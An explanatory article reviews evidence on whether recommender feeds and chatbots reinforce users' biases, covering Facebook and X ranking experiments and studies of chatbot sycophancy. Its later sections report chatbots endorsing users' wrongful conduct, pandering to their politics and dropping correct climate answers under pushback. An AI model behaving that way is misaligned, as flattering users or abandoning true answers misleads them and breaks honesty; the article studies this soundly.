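# Do AI systems reinforce human biases? Evidence and causes in recommender feeds and chatbots

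## What would count as an AI system reinforcing a bias?

Recommender feeds, search engines and chatbots all tailor what they show to the person using them. A recommender feed is a list of posts, videos or products that software orders by how it predicts each user will respond. A chatbot writes its reply to a message that often reveals what the user already thinks. Because these systems respond to people's existing habits and opinions, critics have long suspected that they strengthen those opinions. For feeds and personalised search, the best-known version of this suspicion is the "filter bubble", a term coined by the activist Eli Pariser. For chatbots, the usual term is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the facts warrant.

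An AI system reinforces a bias when it leaves a person more biased, or more certain of a biased view, than they would have been without the system. This is hard to establish, mainly because nobody can observe the same person both using the system and going without it.

### How feeds and chatbots arrive at their output

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, sets out how Facebook orders posts from the friends, groups and pages a user follows. The software gathers the available posts and reads signals about each one, such as who wrote it, how the user has dealt with that author before and how many friends liked it. A lightweight model cuts the pile to about 500. Other models predict how the user will respond to each remaining post, and the software turns the predictions into a score and sorts by it, with some adjustment for variety. X,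 formerly Twitter, has published the form of its own score:

score = Σ weight × P(action)

P(action) is the predicted probability that this user will take a given action on the post, such as liking it, replying to it, reposting it or lingering on it. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. X lists fifteen actions, and none of them is a judgement that the post is true.

This recorded behaviour (clicks, watch time, likes, replies) is called engagement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that platforms rank by engagement because they can see at once how a user responds to a post. A company may care about revenue or whether users keep coming back, but it has no good way to trace either to the choice of one post at one moment.

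A chatbot writes its answers instead of ranking existing posts. Its developers start with a language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next fragment of text. The model learns facts and styles from that writing, along with prejudices that many of the writers shared. Predicting text alone makes a poor assistant, so the developers then use preference training, which adjusts the model toward answers that people, or a model of people, rate higher. In the common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare several answers to the same question. The developers use those comparisons to train a reward model that predicts which answer people would prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the reward model. A rater may prefer an answer because it is accurate or because they enjoy being agreed with, and the comparison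 does not record which.

The feed draws on the user's own past behaviour, while the chatbot reflects the preferences of raters who have never met the user. The chatbot can still pick up the user's initial leaning, meaning what a person believes or is inclined to do before the system responds, because people tend to state it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with a game about sharing three dollars with a stranger, in which the suggested opening message to the chatbot could end with "I'm leaning toward sending a substantial amount." Experimenters can also give a chatbot standing instructions to flatter or to criticise. A default chatbot has no instructions to agree or disagree with the user.

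### The bias people bring with them

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological literature, Nickerson (1998) distinguished people who build a one-sided case without noticing from attorneys, who do so on purpose. People show the bias when defending beliefs they cherish, and also when testing hypotheses in which they have no stake. On controversial issues they tend to think of reasons for their own side and few for the other, though participants in one experiment Nickerson reviewed could give opposing reasons when asked.

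The classic demonstration is *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), which surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and picked 48 with firm, consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read two fabricated studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not, along with criticisms of both. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points better conducted than the other, while opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. After reading the same material, supporters reported being 1.5 points more in favour of the death penalty than before, and opponents 1.7 points more against it.

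Lord and colleagues' finding that people grade evidence by whether it suits them is much better supported than their finding that evidence drives people apart. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online and found the same pattern in both the ratings and the self-reported shifts. But they argue in the paper's online appendix that the shifts do not show that the evidence polarised people. Everyone in the 1979 study read the mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group. The students also estimated their own change of mind, and no replication that measured attitudes before and after had found polarisation on average. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already described polarisation as real but infrequent. In three experiments of their own, including one on gun control with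 a national sample of 2,122, Guess and Coppock randomly varied which evidence people saw. Any change in views was toward the evidence.

### Four claims under one name

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that crime in his city has risen over the past ten years. Someone who complains that the chatbot reinforced the man's bias could mean any of four things.

People who say a chatbot reinforces a bias may mean that it tells users they are right, which anyone can check from the transcript alone. They may also mean that its output carries a bias common in the population. For example, much of what people write about crime may assume that it is rising, and a model trained on such writing might say the same to a user who had expressed no view. Researchers call it bias amplification when the output is more biased than the human data behind it. To detect this, they need to compare the output with that data,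 whatever the user's opinion.

The other two claims concern the man himself. First, his belief may move further in the same direction. He might shift from "somewhat higher" to "much higher", which raises his attitude extremity (the distance of a stated view from the middle of the scale), or he might keep the same estimate and become surer of it. Second, his belief may move away from the truth, which someone would have to check against the crime figures.

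None of these implies the next. The chatbot may agree with the man without affecting his belief, because he expected it to agree. A chatbot may talk a user out of a correct belief, leaving him further from the truth without any flattery. A person can also become more certain without becoming more accurate. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse an ideal reasoner who receives only confirming evidence, and find that the reasoner grows more certain of a wrong hypothesis while getting no closer to the truth. A survey that asked people what they believed, but not how sure they were, would miss this effect.

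Agreement is not a fault when the user is right, either. If a woman thinks that a mole that has changed shape needs a doctor's attention, a chatbot should tell her she is correct, and it is good if she leaves the conversation more convinced. Raising objections for the sake of balance would serve her badly. Simply counting how often a chatbot agrees with users therefore cannot measure sycophancy. Researchers need to use questions with known answers or ask the same factual question from opposite sides. If a chatbot assures one user that crime has risen and another that it has fallen, in the same city over the same years, it has wrongly agreed with at least one of them.

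The thirty tasks in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment include estimating a tax bill, which has a right answer, and deciding how much money to give to a stranger, which does not. On the second kind of question, researchers can observe whether people move further in the direction they were leaning, but they have no right answer to compare that movement with. Tests with a simulated user, in which one language model plays a person and another replies, have a similar limit. They can show at length what a chatbot will say, but not how a person would have interpreted it.

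### Slanted advice and converging choices

A chatbot can argue mostly for a person's initial view and still make their estimate less extreme, as this invented example shows. People estimate what percentage of new restaurants in their city are still open after three years. They first say whether they lean toward a high or low figure, and are then randomly assigned to answer alone or after talking to a default chatbot. The chatbot gives people who lean high seven arguments for a high figure and three for a low one, and does the reverse for people who lean low. Among those who answer alone, the average estimate is 70% for people who lean high and 30% for people who lean low. Among those who talk to the chatbot first, the averages are 66% and 34%.

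The advice was slanted toward each user, and yet the two groups ended closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann define divergence as the difference in average choices between people who lean up and people who lean down, and they ask whether AI widens or narrows it. In the example the change is

(66 − 34) − (70 − 30) = 32 − 40 = −8.

A positive number would mean that the chatbot had caused divergence, leaving opposed people further apart than they would have been without it. The negative number means that it caused convergence. A chatbot can slant its advice toward each user and still have this effect, because a user who expects it to take his side can discount its support and learn something from the three arguments against him. Readers of job references likewise expect praise, so they pay attention to how much there is and what it leaves out. Conlon and Schwardmann offer a similar explanation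 for their own experiment, in which the advice was slanted but choices converged.

Whether a chatbot seems to reinforce or reduce a bias depends heavily on the баseline. Here are the same chatbot users, with their gap of 32, compared with five baselines. All the numbers are again invented.

| Baseline | High leaners | Low leaners | Gap | Apparent effect of the chatbot on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
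| The users' own first guesses | 60 | 40 | 20 | +12 |
| No AI | 70 | 30 | 40 | −8 |
| A critical chatbot | 58 | 42 | 16 | +16 |
| A friend's advice | 72 | 28 | 44 | −12 |
| An encyclopaedia article | 62 | 38 | 24 | +8 |

A comparison group without AI is needed to tell whether a chatbot pushed people apart, because people also drift from their first guess when they think a question over by themselves. In this case, they drifted further than the chatbot's users did. Without that group, a researcher who recorded only first guesses and final answers would have reported that the chatbot had pushed people apart.

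Comparing a flattering chatbot with a critical one tests what happens if a company makes its product flatter people instead of challenging them. Cheng et al. (2026) ran experiments of this type. In one, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, participants read replies from either a sycophantic model or a model instructed to be critical but polite. A difference between those groups is good evidence that flattery matters. But as Conlon and Schwardmann point out, it doesn't show whether people would have been better off without the chatbot, because the critical model may have influenced them too.

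Human advice is the relevant baseline for someone who would otherwise have asked a friend. Cheng et al. compared AI models with people only on their output, and found that on requests for personal advice the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than crowdsourced human responses did. This is a relative figure, so if the humans had affirmed 40 of every 100 askers, the models would have affirmed about 60. The comparison shows that the models were more lenient than strangers online, but not whether the strangers were too harsh. Comparing a chatbot with a neutral source, such as the encyclopaedia article, helps separate what people learned from how the chatbot treated them, because the neutral source gives them facts without a conversation.

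The natural way to start testing whether AI reinforces a bias is to compare people who use it with a group that doesn't, provided that group makes decisions the way people really would without AI. Few people make important decisions without any outside input. The baseline is harder to define for feeds. The obvious comparison is a newest-first list, which Meta offers on Facebook, but such a list favours whoever posts most often and contains only accounts the user chose to follow.

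Even against the right baseline, convergence need not make estimates more accurate. If half of the restaurants in the example survive, both groups moved toward the truth, and the average miss of the two group estimates fell from 20 points to 16. If 80% survive, the high leaners' miss grew from 10 to 14 while the low leaners' fell from 50 to 46, so the average miss stayed at 30. Guess and Coppock point out that, for evidence in general, some people may move the wrong way even when the average moves the right way, whereas an average that moves the wrong way proves that some people did. The chatbot could have moved a few of the high leaners up to 90 even though their group ended at 66.

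## Do recommender feeds strengthen the views people already hold?

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Eli Pariser argued that personalised services were isolating people with their own opinions. He described a loop in which a company works out who a user is and what they like, supplies whatever fits best, and then uses their response to improve the fit. He expected users to see fewer opposing views without realising it. He gave the example of two friends who searched Google for "Egypt" in 2011, only one of whom got prominent links to the revolution then under way.

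The hypothesis holds only if the ranking shows people more from their own side than they would otherwise have seen, and seeing it changes them. Their opinions might become firmer or more extreme, or they might come to dislike people who disagree, which political scientists call affective polarization. Researchers often measure this dislike by asking people to rate how warmly they feel toward each party from 0 to 100 and taking the difference. Someone can warm to the other party without changing their views on tax or immigration, so researchers need to measure opinions and feelings separately.

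Partisans seek out news that fits their views, so comparing people who see a lot of it with people who see little overstates its effect. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2020) found that the correlation between such news in the Facebook feed and hostility to the other party was roughly three to four times as large as the effect he found by experiment.

The best evidence comes from experiments that changed the feeds of randomly chosen users. Levy offered American Facebook users subscriptions to either liberal or conservative news outlets. Meta worked with academics on further experiments during the 2020 presidential election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) moved posts from politically like-minded friends, Pages and groups lower in the feed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes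 and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the ranking with a newest-first list.

Researchers have also run experiments on X without the company's help. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid users to stay on either the ranked feed or the newest-first feed. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in users' feeds.

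| Experiment | Platform and year | People | Length | Change to the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | Facebook, 2018 | 17,635 | About two months | Up to four new liberal or conservative outlets |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, 2020 | 23,377 | Three months | About a third less from like-minded sources |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | More than 40,000 | Three months | Newest-first order |
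| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | 4,965 | Seven weeks | Ranking on or off |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | 1,256 | Ten days | Hostile partisan posts higher or lower |

### How much of the slant comes from the ranking?

Facebook users see much more content from their own political side than from the other. Nyhan and colleagues measured this using Meta's records on American adults and software that estimated each person's politics. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Only about one user in five got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Most of what users saw was not political. News made up 6.7% of the median user's feed, and explicitly political content made up 6.9%.

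These shares reflect whom people befriend and follow as well as how Facebook ranks the posts. Levy could separate the two because he had decided at random which outlets to offer to whom. About half of the people in each group subscribed to at least one, and a browser extension on some participants' computers recorded what then appeared in their feeds. He wrote the number of posts a person saw from an outlet as

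E = S × A × U

where S is whether the person subscribed, A is the share of the feed that the outlet's posts took up once they had, and U is the total number of posts the person saw. Any of these can produce a gap between congenial and opposing outlets.

In an invented example, people offered opposing outlets subscribe to one on average. That outlet fills 1% of their feed, so 10 of the 1,000 posts they see come from it. People offered congenial outlets subscribe to 1.2 on average, and each fills 1.6% of their feed, so about 21 of the 1,100 posts they see come from those outlets. The first group would have seen 2 more posts from the outlets they were offered if they had subscribed as often as the second group, 6 more if the ranking had given each outlet as large a share of the feed, and 1 more if they had used Facebook as much. The other 2 posts in the 11-post gap come from the three factors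 multiplying one another.

In Levy's data, too, the ranking accounted for the largest part of the gap. Among liberals, Fox News subscribers saw fewer posts from Fox News than MSNBC subscribers saw from MSNBC. The American Economic Association's *The Facebook filter bubble* (2021) contrasts this with cable companies, which do not cut Fox News programming for liberals. The ranking responds to signals such as past engagement, which tend to correlate with a user's politics, and Levy does not think Facebook set out to filter by belief.

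In Levy's control group, which received no offers, however, the posts in people's feeds were no more congenial than the outlets they already followed. Levy suggests that someone who subscribes to an opposing outlet without being prompted is probably unusually interested in it, so the ranking is less likely to hide its posts. If users follow only congenial outlets, even a more balanced ranking would have little opposing news to show them.

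The newest-first experiment tested the ranking across the whole feed. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of the ranked Facebook feed and 48.1% of the newest-first feed. The share from the other side was also higher in the ranked feed, at 20.7% against 18.7%, so in both feeds people saw about 2.6 posts from their own side for every one from the other. The ranking had favoured partisan sources of both kinds over moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. However, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher in the newest-first feed.

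On X in 2023, the ranking algorithm showed Democrats a larger share of conservative posts. Gauthier and colleagues found that these posts made up 9.3% of the political content in Democrats' ranked feeds, compared with 5.4% in their newest-first feeds. For Republicans and independents, the corresponding figures were 54.2% and 52.4%. However, the ranking promoted political activists from a user's own side more strongly than those from the other side, which is closer to what Pariser predicted.

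YouTube bases its suggestions partly on what a person has already watched, so its influence is hard to separate from the viewer's own taste. To separate them, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) built automated accounts that copied the viewing histories of real people. Some accounts then kept copying the person's choices, while others switched to following YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules. On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material than the real people did, and the difference was largest for the heaviest partisan viewers. The result applies to YouTube after it changed its recommendations in 2019, and because the accounts were automated, the study could not test whether the videos changed viewers' opinions.

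### Feelings toward the other party

Researchers usually report these effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. A shift of 0.03 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st.

After two months, people Levy had offered opposing news outlets were 0.03 standard deviations less hostile to the other party than people he had offered congenial ones. Among those who took up the offer, the difference was 0.06. On the 100-point scale, the gap in warmth toward the two parties shrank by 0.58 points for everyone who got the offer and 0.96 for those who subscribed. That gap had grown by 3.8 to 10.5 points in the United States over the twenty years to 2016, depending on which survey respondents one counts. Most of the effect seemed to come from opposing news making people less hostile, while congenial news had little effect.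 Levy is cautious about this finding because people in the control group were more likely to complete the final survey.

Facebook's estimated effect depends on what its feed is compared with. Levy estimated that a feed with equal amounts of news from each side would narrow the gap in warmth by 3.9 points, but few people read such an even mix anywhere. If the feed matched the mix of news sites that the same people reach without social media, the gap would narrow by only 0.24 to 0.62 points.

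The Meta experiments found no measurable effect on affective polarization. Nyhan and colleagues cut the share of like-minded content from 53.7% to 36.2%, with a sample large enough to detect a change of 0.019 standard deviations. Guess and colleagues found no significant change from the newest-first feed, and switching X's ranking on or off made no significant difference either.

Piccardi and colleagues varied the tone of the posts people saw instead of which side the posts came from. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and a browser extension moved those posts up for some users and down for others. Their 2025 paper in *Science* reports that feelings toward the opposing party shifted by slightly more than two points out of 100, becoming warmer among people who saw fewer of these posts and colder among people who saw more.

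This may help to explain why the Facebook experiment had so little effect. The average participant in Nyhan and colleagues' treatment group saw about 50 fewer like-minded posts a day than the control group, but only about one fewer uncivil post. If hostile posts are what turn people against their opponents, the researchers removed mostly harmless posts. However, the newest-first feed also reduced uncivil content on Facebook, and hostility there did not fall, which counts against this explanation. Piccardi and colleagues' extension picked out posts that attacked political opponents, whereas Meta's measure of incivility covered rude language in general, so the two may not be comparable.

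Even leaving Facebook has an uncertain effect on how people feel about the other party. Levy cites an experiment by Allcott and colleagues (2020) in which a month without Facebook narrowed the gap in warmth toward the two parties by 2.09 points, which was not statistically significant. The experiment's overall index of polarization did fall, but it included a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, which measures exposure rather than dislike.

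### Opinions on policies and politicians

In most of the experiments, people's opinions barely changed. In Levy's experiment, liberal and conservative outlets changed which news sites people visited, but their effect on political opinions was only 0.005 standard deviations. The largest effect consistent with the data was 0.8% of the difference in opinion between liberals and conservatives.

Nyhan and colleagues measured eight outcomes, including how extreme participants' ideology was and whether they believed false claims that suited their party. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight. Participants saw fewer like-minded posts, but they were more likely to react to, comment on or share the ones they did see.

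Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a platform supplies more of the content people already agree with, which experiments that only reduce such content cannot show. They ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that imitated YouTube and used real videos. Some participants got balanced recommendations, and others got recommendations slanted toward one side, including sequences meant to draw viewers toward more extreme material. The slanted recommendations had limited effects on policy attitudes. However, the exposures were short, and participants were using the site because researchers had asked them to.

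Opposing content can also backfire. Bail and colleagues (2018) paid Twitter users to follow automated accounts that reposted messages from the other side, and found that the users' views moved further away from it. Levy found no such backlash on Facebook. He suggests, plausibly, that this is because his participants saw posts from news outlets instead of opinion leaders and weren't paid to keep reading.

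Gauthier and colleagues did find that a feed could change opinions. Among the 1,206 participants who had been using the newest-first list before the study, those who switched to the ranked feed moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on policy and current events, enough to take someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important. But among the 3,759 participants who had already been using the ranked feed, switching it off changed none of these views.

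The difference is probably due to the accounts people had started to follow. Those who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. If they had gone back to the newest-first feed at the end of the study, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had used newest-first throughout. Longtime users of the ranked feed may have followed such accounts years earlier, and switching the ranking off would not have removed them. The same could be true of the newest-first experiment on Facebook, in which case its null result would be weak evidence about what the ranking had done before the experiment. But people who choose a newest-first feed on X are a minority, 24% of this sample, and may react differently from everyone else for reasons the researchers did not measure.

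A shift to the right would reinforce a Republican's initial leaning, but for a Democrat it would mean persuasion by the other side. When Gauthier and colleagues split the sample by party, Republicans and independents shifted to the right, while Democrats' views hardly changed. This suggests that the feed reinforced Republicans' views and left the two parties further apart on these issues. The researchers warn that their sample was too small to test differences between groups reliably, so this is only a reasonable guess.

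### Years of use and whole networks

Gauthier and colleagues' result shows why finding no effect after a few months of altered ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. The adults in the Meta experiments had often used Facebook for years. If the ranking had influenced their opinions or friendships early on, it would have done so in both the treatment and control groups, so comparing the two would not reveal it. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge this and call for longer experiments and studies of new users. They did check whether the effects differed among people who had joined Facebook more recently, and found no difference.

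How Facebook ranked posts during the study is also disputed. Critics pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed around the 2020 election, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. These temporary changes were meant to make untrustworthy news less visible. The criticism applies most directly to the finding that the newest-first feed contained more untrustworthy content, since Meta was trying to reduce such content in the ranked feed used for comparison. The experiment may also have underestimated the effect of Facebook's ordinary ranking on attitudes, if that ranking was more inflammatory than the emergency version.

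This problem affects the like-minded experiment less, because both of its groups used the ranked feed and so both would have received the emergency changes. But the experiment still took place on an unusually restrained version of Facebook, during an election when many people had already made up their minds.

Small effects could also add up. The Meta experiments could not rule out an effect on affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations after roughly six weeks. If an effect that size kept accumulating at the same rate, it would reach a full standard deviation in just under four years, close to the whole rise in American affective polarization between 1978 and 2020 (about 1.1 standard deviations). But an effect might just as well level off after the first month, and nobody has run an experiment long enough to find out.

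Experiments that change the feeds of individual users can also miss some of the effects that worry people. Suppose that ranking by engagement rewards angry posts, and that politicians and newspapers respond by adopting an angrier tone. People in both the treatment and control groups are exposed to that tone, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal the harm they share. To measure it, researchers would need to change the feeds of whole towns or friendship networks and compare them with others.

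Changing a feed for everyone could also have effects that don't appear when only a few thousand people take part. Tech Policy Press notes that participants on the newest-first feeds spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so some of them swapped one company's recommendations for another's. Levy cautions that his estimates assume people would keep using Facebook if it showed them more opposing news. He found weak evidence that participants used it slightly less when he offered them opposing outlets.

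So feeds may have a larger effect than the experiments detected, but other evidence gives reason to doubt that they are the main cause of polarization. Affective polarization in the United States was rising long before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet, and other countries with similar technology have not seen a consistent rise. These trends do not rule out that feeds have contributed since 2012, especially on a platform as political as X.

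### Language models as feed rankers

The experiments above tested rankings based mainly on predictions of what users would click, like or share. Platforms are starting to use language models, which can process the text of posts. In October 2025, Elon Musk announced that X would move its ranking to Grok, his AI company's chatbot model. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) tested how such models select posts when given no information about the user.

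Researchers gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google batches of 100 posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit and asked each model for its top ten. One instruction asked for the posts that would get the most engagement, another asked for the most informative posts, and a neutral one said only "Rank these posts." The researchers ran 5,400 of these rankings and used separate software to score every post for polarization from 0 to 1. Under the neutral instruction, the chosen posts scored 0.21 higher on average than the batches they came from. The increase was 0.16 when the instruction asked for engagement and 0.15 when it asked for informative posts.

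The polarization score, however, may largely reflect whether a post is about public affairs at all. The average score was 0.45 on X, 0.80 on Bluesky and 0.82 on Reddit, close to the share of posts about news and social concerns on each platform (45%, 78% and 82%). The models preferred such posts to ones about daily life, but a feed with more news is not necessarily more divisive. Nobody in this study read the results and reported how they felt.

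The models also favoured left-leaning authors on X, whose share of the chosen posts was about 9 percentage points higher than their share of the posts the models chose from. The models saw only the text of the posts, not who wrote them. Asking them for posts likely to be popular almost removed the difference. A slant like this is the same for every user, so it would suit people on the left and challenge people on the right, much as X's conservative slant in 2023 suited some users and challenged others.

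Pagan and colleagues deliberately left out personalisation, so their audit cannot show whether a language model would rank posts to match a user's politics. Some products now make this possible. Bluesky's Attie, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, builds a feed from a description the user types in. Someone who asks for posts about why immigration is out of control has told the model which way they lean before it ranks any posts.

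## How often do chatbots take the user's side?

Like Attie's users, chatbot users often reveal their leanings through the wording of a request or by stating an opinion. Ethan Perez and colleagues showed in 2022 that when a message began with the user's description of themselves, larger language models were more likely than smaller ones to give the answer such a person would want. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that five chatbots often gave up correct answers when the user challenged those answers, and judged writing more kindly if the user said they liked it. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (2024), Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues entered opinionated statements into five chatbots and found that all tended to agree, some more than others.

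Later tests have found agreement rates from under 0.1% to 98%. The tests used different models, and they also differed in what users said, how hard users pushed, and what researchers counted as agreement.

### Advice about the user's own conduct

Most early tests checked whether a model agreed with a claim. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this misses much of the flattery. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", it has both contradicted and validated the user. So the researchers counted how often models endorsed what the user had done or was considering. They tested 11 models, including widely used ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though this was far fewer than the 102 that Conlon and Schwardmann compared.

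Cheng and colleagues took their prompts from three collections. The first contained general requests for advice. The second contained posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers used only posts where readers had voted against the writer. The third contained statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as submitting work with a former supervisor's signature pasted onto it.

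| Prompts | Number | Models endorsed the user | Humans endorsed the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 3,027 | About 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts where the crowd blamed the writer | 2,000 | 51% | 0%, by selection |
| Harmful or dishonest acts | 6,560 | 47% | No comparison |

The paper's headline figure of 49% is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. For requests for advice, the paper's chart shows how far each model is from the human rate of 39%. The models average 48 points above it, at about 87%, which is more than twice the human rate. On the Reddit posts, the difference is 51 points, and there is no meaningful ratio because the human rate is zero.

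These rates leave out replies that took no clear side. For the typical model, they cover only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful acts. When a model took a clear side on a user's plans, it nearly always supported the user, but clear endorsements made up only about a quarter of all replies to requests for advice and roughly a tenth of all replies about harmful acts. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports that the findings hold under other definitions, including one that counts implicit approval.

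The human answers in the preprint came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. These probably reflect American norms, and readers may vote for bluntness that they would not want from a friend. On the Reddit posts, a model that answered at random would also have cleared about half of the writers, so the 51% alone cannot distinguish flattery from poor judgement. Flattery is the more likely explanation given the high rate on ordinary advice, but a fuller test would also need the models' verdicts on writers whom the crowd had cleared.

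### Opposite findings about political conversations

Two analyses of political conversations from March 2026 seem to contradict each other. In his Financial Times column *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch concluded that all the chatbots he tested nudge people away from the most extreme positions. Grok guided conversations toward the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek toward the centre-left. On average, hardliners on both sides moved away from the extremes, even when the chatbot knew their politics.

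Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, tested ChatGPT and Grok on immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, and found that both adapted to the user's politics. According to the abstract, the chatbots moved toward users' initial views in 60–90% of conversations. The study used simulated users, so it could not show whether the chatbots changed real people's beliefs.

Burn-Murdoch's data on political opinions came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, as Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes. UnHerd (2026) published a hostile review by James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, which describes what happened next. A language model played each user and discussed politics with a chatbot. Burn-Murdoch then worked out the user's final view with a weighted average:

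final view = 0.8 × user's initial view + 0.2 × chatbot's reply

Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% weight has no sound basis, because the experiment Burn-Murdoch cited for it tested chatbots instructed to persuade people. The form of the equation matters as much as the weight. An invented example shows what the equation gives for three kinds of chatbot. Opinions run from 0 to 100, and two users start at 10 and 90.

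| Chatbot's behaviour | Reply to the user at 10 | Reply to the user at 90 | Final views | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the same to both | 50 | 50 | 18 and 82 | 64 |
| Goes halfway to meet each user | 30 | 70 | 14 and 86 | 72 |
| Agrees completely | 10 | 90 | 10 and 90 | 80 |

The users began 80 points apart. Under the equation, a chatbot that moves halfway toward each user's opinion brings them closer together, even though it is plainly pandering. A chatbot that agrees with everything leaves the gap unchanged, and only a chatbot more extreme than the users would widen it. The equation also has no term for certainty, so it can't account for a user who keeps the same opinion but holds it more firmly after hearing that it is right.

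Bisbee and colleagues' design, by contrast, makes a finding of agreement more likely, because the simulated user kept pressing its case and also judged whether it had succeeded. The researchers had a DeepSeek model play five characters, from a populist right-winger to an anti-establishment left-winger, each in three tones of voice. They instructed it to win the chatbot over, and to end the conversation with one codeword when it had succeeded or another if it decided that the chatbot would never agree. The share of conversations that ended in agreement ranged from 50% to 98% across the combinations of character and tone.

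Bisbee and colleagues had GPT-4o read the conversations to check whether the simulated characters had drifted toward the chatbot instead, and it found that they seldom gave up their positions. A more serious problem is that agreement is not necessarily sycophancy, because a chatbot could reasonably accept much of what the characters argued. For example, the populist right-winger held that people have a right to question official medical claims, and the mainstream liberal held that American elections are overwhelmingly secure. Bisbee and colleagues also describe their estimates as upper limits, because the characters expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most real users would.

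The two studies could be describing the same behaviour. In the middle row of the table, the chatbot moves 20 points from the centre toward each user and stops 20 points short. Bisbee and colleagues looked for that movement, while Burn-Murdoch's equation depends on the remaining distance. His finding is good evidence that chatbots tend to state more moderate positions than hardliners do, but weak evidence about what hardliners would believe after talking to one.

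Chatbots tailor their answers to a user's politics even without the codewords. La Banca (2026) reports that researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil found that models tend to mirror a user's political views when told what they are. In Bisbee and colleagues' study, chatbots tailored their recommendations too. Grok recommended conservative authors to the far-right character more than 90% of the time and to the far-left one less than 4% of the time. The far-left character was one of five but received 39% of ChatGPT's recommendations for health-food and vegan restaurants.

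### Facts under pressure

After each conversation, Bisbee and colleagues asked the chatbot factual questions, including whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave the far-right character an explicit "no" roughly 60–70% of the time, compared with more than 85% for the centrist and liberal characters. The other replies to conservatives typically acknowledged "concerns" before saying that investigations had found no evidence, or said there was no credible evidence of widespread fraud. These replies were softer but did not endorse the false claim.

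On other subjects, ChatGPT's factual answers hardly changed with the user's politics. It denied practically every time that vaccines do more harm than good, and its explanation of global warming showed no political pattern. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* reports similar results for models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The models rejected all eleven myths tested, even when the user posed as a convinced believer, though their replies to the believer were harder to read.

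Chatbots do worse when the user disputes the answer itself. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a test in which researchers objected to correct climate answers from 15 models by simply disagreeing, pretending to be experts or citing made-up evidence. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, reports that all 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers, most of them at the first objection. This is compatible with the steady climate answers in Bisbee and colleagues' study, because the characters there argued about immigration, elections and vaccines and never challenged what the chatbot said about the climate.

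The UNESCO test gives no results for individual models, and Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) notes that the finding does not mean every model changed every answer. Illingworth tried the same three kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations. Only ChatGPT gave way. It stopped correcting him when he claimed to be a scientist. About nine conversations per chatbot is too few to rank them, but the result suggests that the problem had not disappeared from popular products by December 2026.

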